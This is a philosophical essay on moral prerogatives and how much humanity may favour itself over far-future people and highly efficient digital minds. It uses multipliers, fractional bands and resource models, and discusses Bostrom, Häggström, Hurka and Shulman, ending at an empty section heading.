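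The other reason is that helping people adds more meaning to our lives when the good we do expresses who we are. He compares a mother who raises her daughter with great devotion and a sperm donor who wanted to father a happy person. The daughter's good life adds more meaning to the mother's life than to the donor's, even if he could have predicted how the daughter would turn out. Our relation to people a million years from now is like the donor's relation to the daughter, because almost everything that makes their lives good will have causes we can't foresee or control.

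Riedener argues that these considerations at least give us prerogatives, since morality can't demand that we ignore them entirely. He recognises that a multiplier is not enough, because far-future people would still dominate our concerns if we gave them a hundred thousand times less weight. He also doubts that a multiplier captures why people resist the longtermist argument, since his own version, which involves 10²⁴ future people, would be no easier to accept with 10³³. He concludes that at some point, in some contexts, our contemporaries have lexical priority, so that no number of far-future people can outweigh them.

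Riedener's case rests only partly on people reacting alike to 10²⁴ and 10³³, which a longtermist could attribute to their inability to grasp either number. He also describes an Eritrean politician, committed to improving her country's schools, who comes to base every choice on the far future, including her job, her spare time and her vote. She treats any nearer good as a means or a tie-breaker. He objects to letting distant stakes govern everything she does, and thinks nobody could demand such a life of her. But he accepts that people could take quite considerable action for the far future without their lives becoming inauthentic or meaningless, and that we should spend much more on it than we do.

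Riedener also concedes that if we could somehow directly save quadrillions of our contemporaries, that would outweigh almost any competing concern. He thinks large numbers have less force only when the people are profoundly different and distant from us. This concession matters a great deal for humanity because digital minds living alongside us wouldn't be distant, and we could help them directly by handing over resources. Their lives might still be too strange for us to appreciate, though Riedener grants that this problem would disappear if welfare consisted only of pleasure. And a single large transfer needn't alienate people from the rest of their lives, as long as they keep enough to go on living them.

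### Whether survival counts as minor

What the Stakes-Sensitivity Principle requires of humanity depends on what "comparatively minor" means. If it means small relative to the stakes, humanity's survival could count as minor. If eight billion people have to die so that 10¹⁶ others can live, their loss is less than a millionth of the gain. But on that reading a parent's permission to save her child would also become minor once enough lives were at stake, and Greaves and MacAskill explicitly allow that this permission may be absolute. "Minor" is better read as describing what the favoured party would have to give up, so that luxuries count as minor but the survival of a whole population does not. On this reading the principle doesn't require humanity to die out, but it also doesn't establish a permission to survive however much others would lose.

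The principle also has a gap when there are intermediate options. Suppose humanity can keep everything, give up all its luxuries, or give up both its luxuries and its means of survival, and only the last option does enough good to count as near-best. That option threatens a serious prerogative, so the principle doesn't apply. As worded, it wouldn't even require humanity to give up its luxuries, although this might save an enormous number of others. A defender could close this gap by applying the principle to each pair of options, as Scheffler does with his own test. Humanity then couldn't keep its luxuries merely because a still better option would destroy humanity.

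Unruh's view would protect those luxuries as well as humanity's survival, however many others stood to gain, provided humanity helps often enough. Like Noggle's imperfect duty, this requirement is hard to apply to a population that faces only one enormous choice. If there are many opportunities to help, the view is very permissive. Humanity could leave a galaxy idle that it had no use for, even if trillions of others could have lived there and humanity would have lost nothing by letting them in. A separate duty of rescue would rule this out only if those others already existed and needed the galaxy to survive.

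## Bands set as a fraction of the best outcome

Greaves and MacAskill use the idea of a near-best option to say what people must do when the stakes are high, but it could also define a permission. If 90 per cent of the best is enough, people may spend the remaining 10 per cent on themselves. A fractional band is a rule of this kind. It makes an option permissible when

V ≥ (1 − e)V*,

where V is the impartial value of the option, V* is the value of the best option available, and e is the fraction that the agent may forgo.

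The allowance, eV*, grows with the value of the best outcome. If e is 0.1, an agent may forgo 100,000 units of welfare when the best outcome is worth a million, and 100 million units when it is worth a billion. A fixed multiplier gives an allowance of kC, which depends only on what the favoured party would lose, so it does not change when the best outcome improves.

Larger stakes therefore affect a band and a multiplier in opposite ways. Suppose that humanity can favour itself only if a fixed share of the future is lost. Whether a band permits this choice doesn't depend on how large the future is, but a multiplier eventually forbids it as the future grows. If the loss to others is instead a fixed number of lives, a band permits the choice once the future is large enough, while the size of the future makes no difference under a multiplier.

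Even a very small e permits a very large loss. If e is 10⁻¹¹, or one part in a hundred billion, and the best outcome contains 10⁵² lives, the rule permits humanity to forgo 10⁴¹ of them, about 10³¹ for each person now alive. The table compares this allowance with what a multiplier of 10 permits when all eight billion people would otherwise die.

| Lives in the best outcome | Lives humanity may forgo if e is 10⁻¹¹ | Lives humanity may forgo if k is 10 |
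|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ | 10⁵ | 8 × 10¹⁰ |
| 10³² | 10²¹ | 8 × 10¹⁰ |
| 10⁵² | 10⁴¹ | 8 × 10¹⁰ |

The band is stricter than the multiplier until the best outcome contains about 8 × 10²¹ lives. Above that, it is more generous, and increasingly so as the estimated number of future lives rises. In a passage from *Superintelligence* (2014), posted online as *Nick Bostrom how big is the cosmic endowment*, Bostrom estimates that 10⁵⁸ or more human lives are possible, which would raise the allowance to 10⁴⁷.

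### Bostrom's galaxy reserve

The fraction 10⁻¹¹ comes from the same book, where Bostrom considers what goals people should give a machine far more intelligent than they are. Under one proposal, which he calls moral rightness, the machine would work out what is objectively right and do it. It might succeed where humans have so far failed, but what is right may be bad for us. Under a weaker proposal, moral permissibility, the machine would do what humanity would want if it had thought the matter through, except where that is morally impermissible.

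The weaker proposal protects humanity only if some of the permissible options are good for humanity. *Superintelligence odds and ends II* (Häggström 2014) quotes Bostrom on what would follow if hedonistic utilitarianism were true. On that theory, an act is permissible only if no other feasible act would produce a greater balance of pleasure over suffering, so the machine would have no latitude. It might turn the whole accessible universe into "hedonium", matter organised to produce as much pleasure as possible, by building computers that run pleasurable experiences. Simulating existing human brains isn't the most efficient way to produce pleasure, so we would probably all die.

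Bostrom suggests a compromise in which the machine turns almost everything into hedonium but sets aside a small preserve, say the Milky Way. A hundred billion galaxies would still go to producing pleasure, and humans and other animals would have one galaxy where they could flourish for billions of years and perhaps develop into something better. The preserve takes up about one part in 10¹¹ of the total, so it just fits within a band of that width. If the 10⁵² possible lives were spread evenly among the galaxies, the preserve would displace 10⁴¹ lives.

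Bostrom doesn't present this as a prerogative. He says that anyone who prefers the preserve, as he is inclined to, lacks "an unconditional lexically dominant preference for acting morally permissibly", meaning that they would sometimes knowingly do something impermissible. He claims only that such a person can still give morality great weight. A fractional band would make choosing the preserve permissible, which is a stronger claim and one that hedonistic utilitarianism denies.

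Ten years later, in a draft called *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (2024), Bostrom wrote that it may be objectionable to focus exclusively on the welfare of humans and other terrestrial beings, and compared such a focus to an individual's selfishness. This is compatible with his earlier view, since someone who gives up all but one galaxy doesn't focus exclusively on human welfare.

One clear attraction of a fractional band for humanity is that what it permits needn't depend on how efficiently other beings turn resources into well-being. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* warns that "super-beneficiaries", beings that are superhumanly efficient at this, could make common moral norms much more demanding for everyone else. If every galaxy could support a thousand times as much welfare, the preserve would deprive others of a thousand times as much, but their loss would still be one part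 in 10¹¹.

### Value that the choice doesn't affect

Häggström objects that the fraction is the wrong measure. He imagines Bostrom doing the last piece of programming, which will decide whether the whole universe becomes hedonium or the Milky Way is set aside. The two outcomes differ only in what happens in the Milky Way, so Häggström thinks what happens elsewhere is irrelevant to whether the choice is moral. Bostrom might be choosing a galaxy with 10²⁴ thriving beings over one with 10⁴⁵ even happier ones. Häggström asks whether this would not be vastly more immoral than anything people have ever done on Earth. He suggests that defending the choice by pointing to the other galaxies may be as misguided as excusing a murder because more than seven billion other people are still alive.

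The comparison with murder is a little unfair, because a murderer violates his victim's rights, and nobody yet has a right to live in a Milky Way made of hedonium. But the objection doesn't depend on killing, since a lifeguard who lets a swimmer drown can't excuse himself by pointing to the billions of people who are safe either. Häggström also admits that he shares Bostrom's preference and might find the argument from fractions tempting if the decision were his. He doubts only that acting on it would be consistent with giving morality great weight.

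Bostrom has some defense on that narrower question, because the fraction someone keeps can be evidence of how much she cares. Someone with $100 billion who gives away all but one dollar keeps the same fraction as the preserve does, and she plainly cares a great deal about the cause. But a band is supposed to settle what is permissible, and her earlier gifts don't make it permissible to keep the last dollar if it would save a thousand lives and she would hardly miss it.

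We can turn Häggström's point into a test by varying the value that the choice doesn't affect. Suppose that Parfit's man could save a stranger's life by giving up his umbrella, that e is 10⁻¹¹, and that each life counts as one unit. If the only lives are those of the eight billion people alive now, he may forgo at most 0.08 of a life, so he must give up the umbrella. Now suppose that 10¹⁶ people will live in the future, whatever he does. The allowance rises to 100,000 lives, so he may keep the umbrella even if 100,000 strangers die, although he and each stranger stand to lose exactly what they did before.

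With the smaller total, the band is too narrow. It allows a loss of only 0.08 of a life, so the man would have to die to save two strangers. In a world with only its present population, a band of 10⁻¹¹ is hardly different from the consequentialism that prerogatives were meant to soften. To let someone forgo even one life out of eight billion, e would have to rise to 1.25 × 10⁻¹⁰, and the same band would permit humanity to forgo more than 10⁴² of the 10⁵² lives.

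The formula also fails when the best available outcome contains more suffering than happiness. V* is then negative, so (1 − e)V* is higher than V* and even the best option falls below the threshold. Setting the allowance at e times the absolute value of V* would fix this, but the allowance would then shrink to almost nothing if happiness and suffering almost cancelled out across the universe, however much the agent stood to lose.

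### Measuring the improvement instead

A better version of the rule measures how much of the possible improvement an option achieves. In *Satisficing and Substantive Values* (2014), Hurka calls this comparative satisficing. It requires an agent to make some reasonable percentage of the largest improvement he can, and elsewhere he gives two thirds as an example. If V₀ is the value of the outcome when the agent leaves things as they are, an option is permissible when

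V − V₀ ≥ (1 − e)(V* − V₀).

Any value that the choice can't affect appears in V, V₀ and V*, so it cancels out. The rule also works with negative totals. The man must now give up his umbrella however many people will live in the future, because keeping it achieves none of the improvement open to him.

But the same reasoning requires him to die for the two strangers. Doing nothing achieves none of the improvement, so it fails the test for any e below 1. The revised rule never lets anyone do nothing when they could make things better, so it gives no protection in a choice between giving everything and giving nothing. Bostrom's preserve passes the test only because the machine has a middle option that improves nearly the whole universe.

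Whether even the preserve passes depends on how we describe the starting point. If the universe would otherwise stay empty, the machine achieves almost all of the possible improvement by converting the other galaxies, so the preserve passes. But if the machine is already about to convert everything and people must intervene to save the Milky Way, V₀ equals V*. No improvement is then possible, and saving the Milky Way makes the outcome worse, so the preserve fails even though the final state of the universe is the same in both cases.

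The verdict also changes if we split the decision in two. Suppose that on Monday people decide what happens to every galaxy except the Milky Way, and they choose the best option, which is to convert them all. On Tuesday they decide about the Milky Way, where the largest possible improvement is a whole galaxy of hedonium. In Häggström's illustration, the preserve would contain one being for every 10²¹ that the galaxy could support, so it fails by an enormous margin. It would have passed if people had made the same arrangements in one decision.

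How much a band of 10⁻¹¹ leaves humanity therefore depends on how large each decision is. If the decision covers the universe, the band leaves humanity a galaxy. If it covers only the Milky Way, which has at least a hundred billion stars, the band leaves one star or a few. If it covers only the Sun, the band leaves energy equal to about 2 per cent of the sunlight that reaches Earth.

Splitting a decision into several can also make the rule too lax. Suppose e is 10 per cent and each choice determines how much is available for the next. An agent who stays within the band every time can then lose more than half of the original amount in seven choices, since 0.9⁷ is about 0.48.

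The original rule, which measures totals, avoids the difficulty on Tuesday because the converted galaxies count towards the total, so the preserve still passes. But the choice can no longer affect the value of those galaxies, and counting value that a choice can't affect is what made it permissible to let 100,000 people die for an umbrella.

Past generosity sometimes excuses people from doing more. Someone who has spent ten years as an aid worker may reasonably stop, because she gave up ten years to do the work. A defender might argue that humanity's decision on Monday should likewise count in its favour on Tuesday, because it has already given up a hundred billion galaxies. But if humanity had no use for those galaxies, it sacrificed nothing, and it is hard to see why giving them up should earn it the right to keep another. Humanity couldn't claim any credit if another civilisation had converted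 them instead.

Scheffler's prerogative doesn't have this problem with the preserve, because humanity's loss and the gain to others are the same whether people make one decision or two. In that respect it is consistent with Häggström's view. Someone can reject his conclusion by arguing that one more galaxy of hedonium adds little value when there are already a hundred billion, but that is a claim about the size of the stakes and could support the preserve without any band.

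### Waste at no cost

A band also ignores what the agent would lose by doing more, so it permits pure waste. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry points out that a rule requiring two thirds of the largest improvement lets someone stop at two thirds even if doing the rest would only mean pressing one button rather than another. In the case of the preserve, humanity could keep the Milky Way and leave it empty, or destroy it, and still be within the band, even though up to 10⁴¹ lives would be lost and nobody would benefit.

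In *Against Satisficing Consequentialism*, Bradley (2006) objects that every version of the view permits agents to bring about a worse outcome in order to prevent a better one. An agent could even go out of his way to stop others from doing good, as long as the outcome stayed within the band.

Hurka rejects comparative satisficing for a similar reason, at least for pleasure and freedom from pain. Under the rule, if you could relieve all of someone's intense pain without sacrificing anything, you do no wrong by relieving only a reasonable percentage of it. If many people are in pain, you may leave some of them without relief. This objection is directly relevant to Bostrom's case, which assumes that only pleasure and suffering matter.

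For values of this kind Hurka prefers absolute-level satisficing, on which we must make sure that people are reasonably happy but needn't make them ecstatic. If everyone were already content, this view would require nothing more of humanity. But when people are far below the threshold and will stay below it whatever we do, it requires us to do everything we can, just as a maximising view does. It could therefore require humanity to give everything it has to help a large population of miserable digital minds.

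The problem with any single cut-off on a scale of value is clearest in a case that Muñoz's *Three Paradoxes of Supererogation* takes from Joe Horton. Two people are trapped in a collapsing building. You can do nothing, save one person, or save both, and you would lose both arms whether you saved one or both. It seems permissible to do nothing and permissible to save both, but wrong to save only one, because you could have saved the other without losing anything more. A cut-off can't give these verdicts, because if doing nothing is good enough, then saving one person, which is better, must be good enough too.

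Muñoz concludes that whether an act is permissible depends on both the reasons for it and the prerogatives that protect it. In his example, doing nothing scores 1 for reasons and 10 for prerogatives. Saving one person scores 5 for reasons and saving two scores 10, and neither scores anything for prerogatives. You aren't required to save two, because 10 is less than the combined 11 for doing nothing. But saving one can't be justified when you could save two, because its total of 5 is less than 10. A band set as a fraction of the best outcome has no equivalent of the prerogative score.

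### Adding a real cost

When Bostrom recommends the preserve, he mentions more than the fraction. He also says that it would sacrifice much less of humanity's own potential well-being. This suggests a combined rule, on which an agent may choose less than the best only if

1. the option achieves at least 1 − e of the best value, and
2. every better option would cost the favoured party at least some amount c.

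The second condition stops humanity from leaving the Milky Way empty. If humanity would lose nothing by letting others use the galaxy, it may not refuse. The preserve can still meet this condition if humanity would lose enough under every better arrangement. If humanity could live just as well on half a galaxy, it would have to give up the other half.

Much then depends on the size of c. If any loss greater than zero is enough, humanity could forgo 10⁴¹ lives to spare itself an afternoon's inconvenience. If c is the loss of humanity's whole existence, the rule avoids this result, but it would require humanity to accept a slightly smaller loss for an almost negligible gain to others. With c that high, the rule resembles a limit on how much anyone can be required to sacrifice, with the band further restricting how much others may lose.

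Adding a condition can only remove permissions, so the combined rule also can't protect anyone the band already failed to protect. If e is 10⁻¹¹ and the world contains only its present population, the man must still die for two strangers. If we measure improvements, the preserve still fails on Tuesday.

A more natural repair is to require that the agent's burden be in proportion to the good forgone. Weber (2025), in *When Enough Is Not Enough*, reaches such a rule after rejecting cut-offs based on value alone. He points out that how good an outcome is often has little to do with how hard it is to bring about. A low cut-off therefore excuses people from easy acts with wonderful results, while a high one requires very burdensome acts that make hardly any difference.

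His own rule has the same structure as Scheffler's, as he points out, although he justifies it differently and doesn't assume that burdens are losses of welfare. An option is impermissible if a better one is no more burdensome, or if the better one's additional good divided by its additional burden is high enough. This rules out both saving only one person in Horton's case and leaving a galaxy empty for no reason. The amount of value elsewhere doesn't matter, since the calculation uses only the differences between options.

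So if we require the burden to be proportionate to the good, we are back to using a multiplier. If eight billion people would die so that 10⁴¹ others could live, the additional good is more than 10³¹ times the additional burden. Keeping the fractional band as well wouldn't help humanity if the preserve had to pass both tests. If passing either test were enough, the preserve would pass, but so would all the waste that the band permits.

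Philosophers also use "band" in a quite different sense, as in Hurka and Esther Shubert's (2012) *Permissions to Do Less Than the Best: A Moving Band*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry cites this paper for the permissive account of prerogatives. According to the entry, people may give their own good somewhat less weight than other people's, as well as somewhat more. For example, you may choose nine units of good for yourself over ten for someone else, or nine for someone else over ten for yourself.

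Together these permissions give a range of acceptable trade-offs between your own good and other people's. You may accept a loss somewhat larger than the gain to others, or refuse a loss unless the gain to others is, say, more than ten times as large. This range doesn't widen when the best outcome contains more lives. At 10³¹ lives for each one lost, the preserve is far outside a range that ends at ten.

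## How much a multiplier lets humanity keep when resources are vast

In most of the choices examined so far, humanity's loss was fixed and the gain to others varied. But humanity can also divide energy and matter, which raises the question of how much of a vast supply it may keep if it leaves the rest to other minds.

A simple model, invented here for illustration, can be used to calculate how much humanity may keep. A ration is the resources that keep one human alive for a year, and R rations are available each year. N humans keep x rations between them, and the other R − x rations support other minds, which get v units of welfare from each ration. The model counts these minds' welfare in full even if they exist only because humans left them the resources, which conflicts with some views about future people.

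### People who gain less from each extra ration

People usually gain less from each extra ration than from the one before, and a logarithm is a standard way to represent this. Suppose a year of life on r rations is worth 1 + ln r units, where r is at least 1. Bare survival, on one ration, is then worth 1 unit, and every tenfold increase in rations adds about 2.3 units.

If humans share their rations equally and cut their total from x to some smaller amount y, the gain to others and the loss to humans are

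G = v(x − y) and C = N ln(x/y).

Scheffler's test lets humanity keep x only if G ≤ kC for every possible cut. Small cuts are the hardest to refuse, because people value their last rations least. Giving up one ration out of x costs humans about N/x units and gives others v units, so humanity may keep x as long as v ≤ kN/x. Rearranged, this is

x ≤ kN/v.

If k is 1, everyone counts equally, and the impartially best allotment for humans is N/v. A multiplier of k lets humanity keep k times as much.

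The amount humanity may keep does not depend on the total, R. Suppose that there are 8 billion humans, k is 1,000 and v is 10. Humanity may then keep 800 billion rations, or 100 per person. That is a tenth of the total if 8 trillion rations are available, and a billionth if 8 × 10²⁰ are available.

In an all-or-nothing choice, humanity may no longer refuse once the supply is large enough. If humanity can divide the supply, a larger total shrinks the fraction it may keep towards zero but doesn't reduce the amount. But each time v, the efficiency with which other minds turn resources into welfare, doubles, the amount humanity may keep halves.

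### When the allowance is too small to live on

The limit is k/v rations per person, which is less than one when v is greater than k. Nobody can live on less than one ration, so the formula no longer applies, and we have to ask whether people may keep the one ration they need. A person who gives it up loses 1 unit, and others gain v units. Since v is greater than k, they may not keep it. Claiming more rations wouldn't help, because each would do a person less good than the first.

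This could happen at ordinary efficiency. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom imagine that the energy needed to sustain one human for a month could sustain ten digital minds for a year. A ration would then support 120 digital minds. If each of their lives is as good as a human life on one ration, v is 120, and a multiplier of 10 or even 100 lets humanity keep nothing.

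| Units of welfare others get from a ration (v) | Rations each human may keep if k is 10 | If k is 1,000 | If k is 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1,000 | 1 million |
| 120 | None | 8.3 | 8,300 |
| 120,000 | None | None | 8.3 |
| 120 million | None | None | None |

If the model undervalues survival, and a year of life on one ration is worth 12 units instead of 1, a multiplier of 10 lets people keep that ration when v is 120. They may not keep a second, which would add less than one unit to their own welfare and could give others 120. At that level of efficiency, people would have to live at subsistence even in a universe with trillions of rations for each of them.

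### A human population that can grow

Human welfare needn't level off if humanity uses the extra rations to support more people. Suppose that each new person lives as well as the last, so that every ration yields h units however many humanity already has. Handing over z rations then gives others vz units and costs humanity hz units. The test is vz ≤ khz, which reduces to

k ≥ v/h.

Both z and R cancel, so humanity may keep everything if k is at least v/h. Otherwise, it may keep only the allowance for people who already exist.

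When v/h is 120, a multiplier of 119 gives humanity no extra resources, while a multiplier of 121 lets it fill every reachable galaxy with human beings. If digital minds were only nine times as efficient as humans, a multiplier of 10 would let humanity keep every galaxy, and the universe would contain about a ninth of the welfare it could have. So a modest multiplier can protect humanity however vast the resources are, provided that human welfare grows in proportion to them and other minds aren't much more efficient.

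That protection depends on who belongs to the favoured party. If humanity gives a galaxy away, no existing person is deprived of the lives that future humans would have lived there. Those lives count towards C only if existing people may favour humans who don't yet exist over digital minds who don't yet exist either. Parents may favour their children, but it is much less clear that anyone may favour strangers a million generations away merely because they would be human. If the prerogative covers only existing people, the logarithmic case applies again.

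It isn't certain that welfare levels off, even for existing people. In *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, Bostrom observes that we would much rather have one galaxy for sure than a 1 per cent chance of a hundred. Someone whose welfare rose in proportion to resources would be indifferent, since the expected number of galaxies is the same. But *Convergence and Compromise*, an essay from Forethought, a research group that studies the long-run effects of AI, says self-interest can be insatiable too. A person might think 2,000 years of bliss twice as good as 1,000, or want as many blissful copies of herself as possible. The essay also estimates that billionaires' giving is only about 6 per cent of what their wealth might earn, which suggests that the very rich still find uses for their money.

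### Why digital minds might be so efficient

Shulman and Bostrom describe nine ways digital minds could become super-beneficiaries, getting far more welfare from resources than humans do. The least speculative is a lower cost of living. Computer hardware will probably become much cheaper to run than a human body, and virtual housing and travel cost less than the physical kind. Digital minds also needn't suffer from disease or ageing.

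Designers might also give digital minds better experiences. Boredom and tolerance wear down human pleasures, but a digital mind could do without either. Its pleasures might be more intense than any a human can feel. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that humans evolved to feel stronger pains than pleasures because a fire can end an animal's chances of reproducing within moments, whereas no single meal matters nearly as much. A designer could make pleasures as intense as the worst pains. If welfare consists in getting what one wants, a mind could fare well by wanting something trivially easy to satisfy, such as for there to be at least fourteen stars, though many theories of this kind exclude preferences that seem unreasonable.

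They also doubt that human-sized minds produce welfare most efficiently, since it would be a coincidence if the best size were ours. If welfare rises more slowly than resource use as minds get bigger, vast numbers of tiny minds would produce the most welfare, and if it rises faster, a few giant ones would.

A computer can copy a mature mind immediately, which saves the resources needed to raise a child, but copying matters more because it increases the number of minds. New minds can keep appearing until they have used all the available resources, which is why, in the model, they gain v units from every ration, however many rations they already have. Running a mind thousands of times faster lets it live thousands of subjective years in one calendar year. But at first, doubling the speed requires almost twice as much hardware, so each subjective year uses about the same amount of resources.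 Speed therefore does little to raise v, though it lets an existing mind keep benefiting from more resources.

The model gives a very different answer if other minds can do neither. Suppose that there are M of them, that the number is fixed, and that their welfare is logarithmic too. Humanity may then keep a share of

kN/(kN + M)

of the total, however large the total is. With 8 billion humans, 8 trillion other minds and a multiplier of 10, that is about 1 per cent, and each person gets richer as the total grows. A limit on copying could therefore matter more to humanity than a higher multiplier, as long as the existing minds didn't absorb the surplus by running faster.

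Shulman and Bostrom reach a related conclusion about universal basic income. If digital minds multiply quickly and have an equal claim to it, an equal payment would fall below what a human needs to live. If the state instead divided the money according to how much each recipient would benefit, it would pay for a year of a digital mind's life before a day of a human's. To avoid both results, the state would have to favour humans, restrict copying, or do some of each. They think limits on copying could be fair, since people would probably accept limits on human births if anyone could produce a baby every few minutes.

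Experts disagree about how much super-beneficiaries will matter in the near term. Respondents to the survey *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) estimated what share of all digital minds' welfare would, ten years after the first digital mind is created, belong to minds with more than 1,000 times the welfare capacity of a typical human. The median answer was 7.5 per cent and the most common was zero. Some respondents thought that welfare might rise more slowly than computing power, or that comparing such different minds makes no sense. Others saw no reason for welfare to stop near the human level.

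These answers aren't estimates of v, because a mind with 1,000 times our capacity for welfare might also use 1,000 times as many resources. The survey report mentions a working assumption that is closer to an estimate of v, that digital minds will start out about as energy-efficient as humans at producing consciousness and then improve. If their lives were also about as good as a human life on one ration, v would start near 1, and a multiplier of 10 would leave each human ten rations. Ten years is also very short compared with the time it would take to settle other galaxies.

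### Leaving humanity one part in ten thousand

Shulman and Bostrom compare three ways of dividing resources. Policy A gives 100 per cent to humans, and policy B gives 100 per cent to super-beneficiaries. Policy C gives super-beneficiaries 99.99 per cent and humans 0.01 per cent. They write that C is approximately 99.99 per cent as good as B for a utilitarian who adds up everyone's welfare, and that it may also be "90+%" as desirable as A from an ordinary human perspective.

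C does well on both measures because super-beneficiaries and humans benefit differently from extra resources. Super-beneficiaries get as much welfare from almost every extra unit as from the one before, so giving up 0.01 per cent of the resources loses them about 0.01 per cent of the value. Humans who already have enormous wealth would gain little from 10,000 times more. The point about humans depends on the "astronomical wealth" that Shulman and Bostrom say digital minds would make possible.

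In the logarithmic model, policy C leaves each person with 9.2 fewer units of welfare than A, however much total wealth there is, because the natural logarithm of 10,000 is 9.2. That loss is ruinous for someone who would have 10 units under A, but much less serious for someone who would have 75.

| Rations per person under A | Rations per person under C | Human welfare under C as a share of A |
|---|---|---|
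| 10⁴ | 1 | 10% |
| 10⁸ | 10⁴ | 53% |
| 10¹⁶ | 10¹² | 76% |
| 10³² | 10²⁸ | 88% |

The last row is roughly what the whole reachable universe could provide. Bostrom's earlier estimates imply about 10¹⁹ stars, each able to run 10²⁵ minds at once. At 120 minds to a ration, that makes about 10³² rations for each person now alive. Even with all these resources at stake, C is slightly less than 90 per cent as good for humans as A in the model. The figure would be higher if human welfare levelled off faster than a logarithm, but only 0.01 per cent if welfare rose in proportion to resources. If people had only 20 rations each under A, C would keep one person in 500 alive.

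A multiplier doesn't permit humanity to keep even the tiny share it gets under policy C. With 10²⁸ rations per person and v at 120, k would have to be above 10³⁰ to permit that. People could give up 99 per cent of what they had under C and each lose only 4.6 of their 65 units, while others gained more than 10³⁰ units for each human. Shulman and Bostrom want to make C more likely, and both A and B less likely, for reasons other than a prerogative: we might be wrong about morality, people hold different values, and a compromise could prevent conflict.

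They recognise that a compromise that looks attractive in advance might be impermissible to carry out once the super-beneficiaries exist. In defence of the compromise, they point out that most people accept protecting minorities who are expensive to support, including elderly and disabled people and the British Royal Family. They also suggest designing digital minds who would want humans to keep their share, though they acknowledge that engineering consent may be objectionable.

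Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, tentatively suggest three minimums for humans, and think the case for each is weaker than for the one before. The first is that everyone should have at least a fantastically good life. The second is that everyone should have at least a quadrillionth of the resources in the accessible universe, if no extraterrestrials have a claim to them. The third is that humanity as it now exists should control a significant fraction of the total, such as 10 per cent. Only the first resembles what a multiplier protects, because it is an amount rather than a share. But if a fantastically good life took 100 rations a year and v were 120, k would still have to be 12,000.

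Forethought considers a similar compromise as a trade between moral views. People with common-sense values could have the Milky Way, much like Bostrom's galaxy reserve, while utilitarians used the other galaxies. Each side would get nearly everything it wanted, even if one were much smaller than the other, because people with common-sense values are easily satisfied. When both sides want as many resources as possible for different purposes, a compromise may give each little more than it would get by using its own resources as it likes.

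### Whether humanity may favour its own kind

All these calculations give humanity a multiplier against digital minds, but humanity may not be entitled to one. Shulman and Bostrom mention the view that a community or species may favour its own members over equally deserving outsiders. States already do this when they spend more on their own citizens than on poorer foreigners. But people have used similar views to justify oppressing other human groups and abusing animals, and Shulman and Bostrom ask whether favouring humans over digital minds would be like a doctrine of racial supremacy.

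We could avoid that charge by saying that we may favour those who share our social lives. As they point out, this would include many digital minds, since we may have closer ties to an AI assistant or colleague than to a human stranger. Those digital minds' losses would then count in C along with humanity's. A prerogative based on social ties therefore protects a community of humans and digital minds, but may not protect every human.

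Bostrom compares exclusive concern for humans with selfishness as part of a more speculative argument. He thinks there is probably a "cosmic host", meaning one or more entities whose preferences prevail at the largest scale. They might be advanced civilisations, superintelligent machines, gods, or whoever is running the simulation if we live in one. The host may have norms, and he argues that newcomers would have moral and prudential reasons to respect them. He thinks exclusive concern for humans would arguably be worse than ordinary selfishness, because humanity's status is so low compared with the host's.

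He allows that these norms might let a civilisation use a portion of its resources for its own purposes. But its own moral views wouldn't determine how far it could pursue its goals at others' expense, so humanity couldn't simply choose a value of k that it found reasonable.

The existence of such a host is conjecture, but the comparison with selfishness doesn't depend on it. If it is wrong for one person to care only about herself, it is hard to see why a species may care only about itself. Someone who keeps a little more than her impartial share isn't selfish, so this objection doesn't apply to every multiplier. It is much stronger in the linear case, where a high enough multiplier lets humanity keep every galaxy, than in the logarithmic case, where humanity gives away nearly everything once resources are vast.

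### Deciding together

A further difficulty arises when people decide as a group. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) presents a model in which ten billion people divide $100 trillion among three uses. The first is their own basic needs, where spending brings diminishing returns. The second is simulations of themselves, and the third is something that everyone values slightly, such as flourishing new civilisations. Each person values a dollar spent on simulations of themselves five billion times as much as a dollar spent on the shared good.

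When everyone decides separately, each person spends $400 on basic needs and the rest on simulations. When they decide together, each dollar a person agrees to contribute brings ten billion dollars to the shared good, which more than makes up for how little each of them values it. They then spend $99 trillion on the shared good and $1 trillion on basic needs. Forethought warns that each person would still prefer to let others pay, so the result depends on taxation or some other way to make people contribute. It also depends on what people are assumed to want. If they always spent a fixed fraction of their money on each use, coordination wouldn't change how much they spent on the shared good.

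The model predicts what people would choose, not what they are permitted to choose, but the same arithmetic applies to prerogatives. Suppose that each human may count her own welfare k times as much as anyone else's, and that her vote will decide whether humanity hands over some resources. She would lose C/N. Everyone else together would gain G minus the losses of the other humans, so she may vote against the transfer only if

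G ≤ C(1 + (k − 1)/N).

With 8 billion people, a voter who multiplies only her own loss by a million may refuse only if digital minds would gain at most about 0.0125 per cent more than humanity would lose. Her loss is such a small part of the total that even a multiplier this large hardly matters. If she were deciding only about her own share, the same multiplier would let her keep it unless others stood to gain more than a million times what she would lose. So for humanity to have a meaningful multiplier in a collective decision, each voter must be allowed to favour other human beings as well as herself, or humanity must have a prerogative of its own.

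## Cost ceilings and multipliers that rise with the cost

Under a fixed multiplier, morality can require any sacrifice if others stand to gain enough. Many people think there are some sacrifices that morality could never require, however much good they would do. Hurka's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry gives the example of being tortured to death, which a person may perhaps refuse even if accepting it would save many lives.

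A cost ceiling turns this thought into a rule. It sets a level of sacrifice, K, and lets the favoured party refuse anything that would cost it more:

if C > K, favouring is permissible, whatever G is.

When C is no greater than K, another test is needed, and the obvious candidate is G ≤ kC. Handing over the store of energy would cost the community 10,000 units. If K is 5,000, the community may keep the store even if a trillion others would gain from having it. If K is 20,000, the ceiling makes no difference, and with k at 10 the community may keep the store only if G is at most 100,000 units, as before.

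Once G is greater than kK, the multiplier no longer permits anyone to refuse a sacrifice below the ceiling. At astronomical stakes, therefore, only K determines which sacrifices may be refused. Humanity may refuse to die out if extinction would cost it more than K, but it must give up its comforts, spare resources and anything else it could lose without exceeding K.

A ceiling of this kind would not undermine Greaves and MacAskill's case for doing more for the far future if, as they think, neither society today nor the vast majority of individuals in rich countries is anywhere near it. They seem to be right, since a ceiling high enough to exclude only ruinous losses does not excuse anyone from small ones. We can know that we are far below the ceiling without knowing where it is, but we would need to know where it is if digital minds could use everything humanity owns.

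### Measuring the sacrifice

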